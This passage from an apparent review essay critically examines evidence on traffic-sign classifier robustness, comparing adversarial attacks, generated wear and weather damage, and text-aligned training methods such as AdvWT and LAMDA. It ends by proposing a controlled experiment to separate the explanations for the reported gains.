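If $r_{SC}$ and $r_{NC}$ were both 0.87, which is plausible for networks of very different ages, the partial correlation would be about 0.01. General quality would then account for almost all of the observed correlation of 0.759. Agnihotri and colleagues do not make this adjustment in their main analysis, whereas Taori and colleagues made a similar one, so both studies can be right. Tests with computed weather may help a carmaker choose a network but provide little evidence about which training method makes networks robust.

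### Shadows, light and patches

There seems to be no comparable study of many sign classifiers in both simulated and real weather, but there is some evidence on whether one adversarial test predicts another. MohajerAnsari and colleagues applied nine standard defences to four networks, using a German and an American dataset, and reported how much each defence changed accuracy on signs altered with light, shadows and patches. This gives 36 combinations of defence and network for each dataset.

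The correlation between changes in accuracy on the light and shadow tests, calculated from these figures, is 0.77 for the German signs and 0.88 for the American ones. Changes on the patch test are almost unrelated to either, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.14. For example, reducing the number of brightness levels per pixel raised one network's accuracy on patched German signs by 9.0 points but lowered it on shadowed ones by 2.9. Changes on the shadow test therefore help predict changes on the light test, but are of almost no use for predicting changes on the patch test.

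The light and shadow tests agree partly because some defences worsened the networks' performance in general. For instance, randomly resizing and padding the picture lowered the scores of two networks by 22 points even on unaltered German signs. The 36 combinations are also not independent, since the same defences and networks recur. Still, all three tests alter the same kinds of sign and were designed to cause errors, so one might have expected them to agree more closely.

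### Training on generated damage

Training experiments can test whether artificial pictures help a classifier recognise real ones. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad and colleagues trained a classifier in three ways and tested it on photographs of real damaged signs. It got 90.1% right with ordinary training, and 93.4% when they applied common corruptions of random type and strength to half of the training pictures. When they instead used damage generated by their method, AdvWT, it got 95.4% right and made less than half as many errors as with ordinary training.

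Irshad and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarially generated damage improves robustness more than generic corruptions do. Their experiment cannot show that the adversarial search matters, because none of the three versions used random damage from the same generator. It is also unclear how much searching went into the training pictures. In a related retraining experiment, they drew the strength of the damage at random and did not look for the worst case for each picture.

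The generator had also learned from photographs of real damaged signs, while the common corruptions contain no information about what rust or peeling paint looks like. The gain could come entirely from those photographs. The method would still be useful, since a developer could turn a small unlabelled collection of damaged signs into a large labelled training set, but the gain would not show whether searching for errors helps.

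The main text does not report how many damaged signs were in the test, where they came from, or whether the generator was trained on any of them. Any overlap could have exposed the classifier to the same scratches that appear in the test, but it could not have leaked the correct classes, because the generator was trained without them.

The number of signs matters because AdvWT's lead over common corruptions is only two points. Treating the two scores as independent, the lead exceeds sampling error at the usual 95% level if

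$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.934\cdot 0.066 + 0.954\cdot 0.046}{n}} < 0.020$$

which takes about 1,000 different signs. The lead over ordinary training needs only about 180. (Comparing the networks sign by sign could reduce both numbers.) It is therefore fairly believable that generated damage helps, and much less certain that it helps more than blur and noise.

Retraining also made the classifiers harder to fool with AdvWT itself, though they remained easy targets.

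| Dataset | Training | Clean signs | Signs under AdvWT's search | Average candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Ordinary | 96.5% | 4.6% | 167 |
| Hybrid | With AdvWT damage | 98.0% | 50.7% | 377 |
| GTSRB-HQ | Ordinary | 99.6% | 1.3% | 32 |
| GTSRB-HQ | With AdvWT damage | 99.6% | 36.4% | 389 |

After retraining, the search still found an error for about half of the Hybrid signs and almost two thirds of the GTSRB-HQ signs. Yet a classifier trained on the same kind of damage misclassified only 4.6% of real damaged signs, so retrained classifiers still seem to make far more errors on searched damage than on typical damage.

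The two scores improved together, but a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Irshad and colleagues could have added a third data point by running AdvWT's search on the classifier trained with common corruptions. If that classifier had scored nearly as badly as the ordinary one, despite being much better on real damage, its AdvWT score would not have reflected a real improvement.

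### Random variation and searched variation

The missing comparison exists for other kinds of change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained sign classifiers on generated changes in brightness, contrast and weather, with and without a search. Their generator $G$ learns from two unpaired sets of pictures, such as dark signs and bright ones. It separates what a picture shows from its conditions, which it describes with a code $\delta$ of eight numbers. Changing the code redraws the same sign in different light. The training aim is

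$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\ell$ for its loss and $\Delta$ for the permitted codes. This is the adversarial training of Wu and colleagues with a generator in place of added pixel noise.

Robey and colleagues tried three versions. The first trains on several random codes for each picture, without maximising the loss. The second draws several sets of random codes and keeps the set with the highest loss. The third uses the gradient of the loss through the generator to find codes that raise the loss. For the two GTSRB tests, they sorted real photographs by brightness or contrast, trained the classifier on the low end and tested it on the high end. The weather tests use the computer-generated conditions of CURE-TSR.

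| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial pixel noise | Random codes | Hardest of several | Search by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, high brightness | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
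| Average | 51.3% | 48.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.4% |

Generated variation raised accuracy in every test, by 8 to 25 points, but only about one point of the average gain came from the search. On the two tests with real photographs, gradient search was 16.5 points better than random codes for bright images and 14.3 points worse for high-contrast ones. The table gives only one accuracy per setting, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after a second training run. Similarly, in the CURE-TSR experiments of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, choosing the hardest learned weather over random weather helped in heavy rain but not in heavy snow.

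Training against small pixel changes lowered the average from 51.3% to 48.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that resistance to pixel noise does not protect against stickers, and extends it to natural changes in brightness and contrast. A network could pass the most studied adversarial test and still do worse on bright photographs than a network trained in the ordinary way.

The gains depend on a generator trained on unlabelled pictures of the new conditions. To test how much this matters, Robey and colleagues took their brightness generator, trained on GTSRB, and used it to train a classifier for CURE-TSR, a dataset that played no part in the generator's training. Accuracy on dark CURE-TSR signs rose from 47.6% to 72.4% with random codes, but only to 67.8% with gradient-based search. So a generator can help on a new dataset, at least with a change as simple as brightness.

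Snow carried over less well. Robey and colleagues trained another generator on the computed snow from the ImageNet corruptions and used it for CURE-TSR's snow, which comes from a different effects program. The gain from random codes was 10.2 points, compared with 22.5 when the generator was trained on CURE-TSR's own snow. More than half of the gain disappeared even though both kinds of snow were artificial. The snow may not be the only cause, because the objects and picture sizes in ImageNet also differ.

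Two networks can also score almost the same at one strength of a corruption and very differently at another. In CURE-TSR's haze at level 3, a network trained with adversarial pixel noise scored 83.8% and one trained with generated haze scored 83.9%. At level 5, the first scored 53.4% and the second 70.1%.

### Searched pictures of one object and errors on another

Training a network on its errors can teach it those particular cases without fixing their cause. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) searched for unusual poses of rendered three-dimensional objects that fooled ImageNet classifiers. Training on such images did not help with adversarial poses of objects that were not in the training data.

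The corresponding risk for signs is that a network learns to recognise a scratched 80 speed-limit sign but gets no better at recognising a scratched roadworks sign. AdvWT applied damage across the whole training set, so its results do not show whether this happens. A developer could easily test for it by adding damage to 30 of GTSRB's 43 classes during training and measuring accuracy on damaged signs from the other 13.

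The generator itself may generalise better to new classes. In another experiment by Robey and colleagues, a generator learned corruptions from ten ImageNet classes and then applied them to training pictures of fifty others. Accuracy on corrupted pictures of those fifty classes rose by 9 to 26 points, depending on the corruption. Unlike in the pose experiment, where transfer failed, the classifier was trained on altered pictures of every class in the test. Together, the two experiments suggest that developers can collect examples of damage from a few types of sign but should add such damage to training pictures of all types.

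### Training with descriptions instead of attacks

LAMDA, the method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in August 2026, made classifiers more resistant to attacks with light, shadows and patches without training them on adversarial images. Since one change in training helped against three such different attacks, it might also help with wear and weather.

Before training, a model that handles pictures and text describes training pictures of each class in a sentence, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder from a CLIP-type model turns the descriptions into one list of numbers per class, and the class names into another. The classifier then trains on the combined loss

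$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}} + \mu L_{\text{proto}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $L_{\text{align}}$ moves an image's features closer to the description of its class, and $L_{\text{proto}}$ makes the scores reflect how similar the class names are, so that confusing two speed limits is penalised less than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ were both 1 in the main test. The text parts are removed after training, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

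On shadowed German signs, the first extra loss alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.0 points, the second alone by 4.9, and both together by 12.5. As a control, MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the text with irrelevant content of the same size. Accuracy on shadowed signs then fell by 6.4 points, which is good evidence that the text's meaning matters and not just the extra losses.

Some of the gain comes from better accuracy overall. ResNet-18 improved by 4.0 points on unaltered German signs, 3.6 on signs altered with light and 4.4 on patched signs, so only its gain on shadowed signs clearly exceeds the general improvement. The results for unaltered signs also need checking, because all four networks are reported to reach 99.99%, or about one error in the 12,630 pictures of the official test set, while the best earlier result from a network designed for GTSRB was 99.81%.

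MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not test LAMDA on any natural shift. Their photographs of a real speed limit sign add the effects of printing and distance to the patch test, but the patch is still adversarial. LAMDA may generalise to foreign signs, since CLIP did best on most of the held-out regions in TS-1M. But LAMDA uses only CLIP's text encoder, and its classifier still learns what signs look like from one country's pictures. Testing the trained networks on Polish signs or on photographs of damaged German ones would take an afternoon and would be more informative than testing a fourth attack.

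### An experiment that would separate the explanations

AdvWT's gain on real damaged signs could come from realistic damage, from stronger damage or from the search. To tell these apart, researchers would train the same classifier in six ways, with the same number of altered pictures wherever they add any:

- A: no altered pictures
- B: common corruptions
- C: random damage from AdvWT's generator
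- D: random damage from the generator, chosen to be as strong as the searched damage
- E: damage that the search has chosen because it fools the classifier
- F: the real photographs from which the generator learned, with class labels added

Strength could be measured by similarity to the clean picture, using SSIM. Version D is the important control because a search tends to choose heavy damage, which may be good for training whether or not it fools the classifier.

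| Comparison on real damaged signs | What a higher score for the first would suggest |
|---|---|
| C against B | Learned damage is better training than blur and noise |
| D against C | Stronger damage is better training |
| E against D | Finding the classifier's own weak points helps |
| E against F | The generator and search add something beyond the photographs |

Robey and colleagues' results suggest that C would do better than B and that E and D would perform similarly. However, these results come from changes in light and weather, which cannot erase part of a digit.

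The test would need at least 1,000 damaged signs that neither the generator nor the classifier had seen, preferably from another collection, with all frames of a sign kept together. People would also have to check a sample of the training pictures. If the search damages an 80 sign until it reads 30 and the label stays 80, version E trains on a wrong label, and it could lose to D for that reason alone. Each version would need several training runs, since one lucky run could easily produce a two-point lead.

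A clear win for E would show that searched damage is good training material, but not that AdvWT's test predicts performance on real damage. Testing that requires many classifiers. Researchers could take thirty networks with different designs and training data, and measure each one's accuracy on clean signs, on random generated damage, under AdvWT's search and on real damaged signs. They would then calculate the partial correlation between accuracy on each type of artificial damage and accuracy on real damage, controlling for clean accuracy. With thirty networks, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

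If random damage predicted the real results as well as the search did, testers who care about ordinary wear could skip the search. They would need up to 450 fewer trial pictures per sign, and would get an average error rate instead of a worst case.
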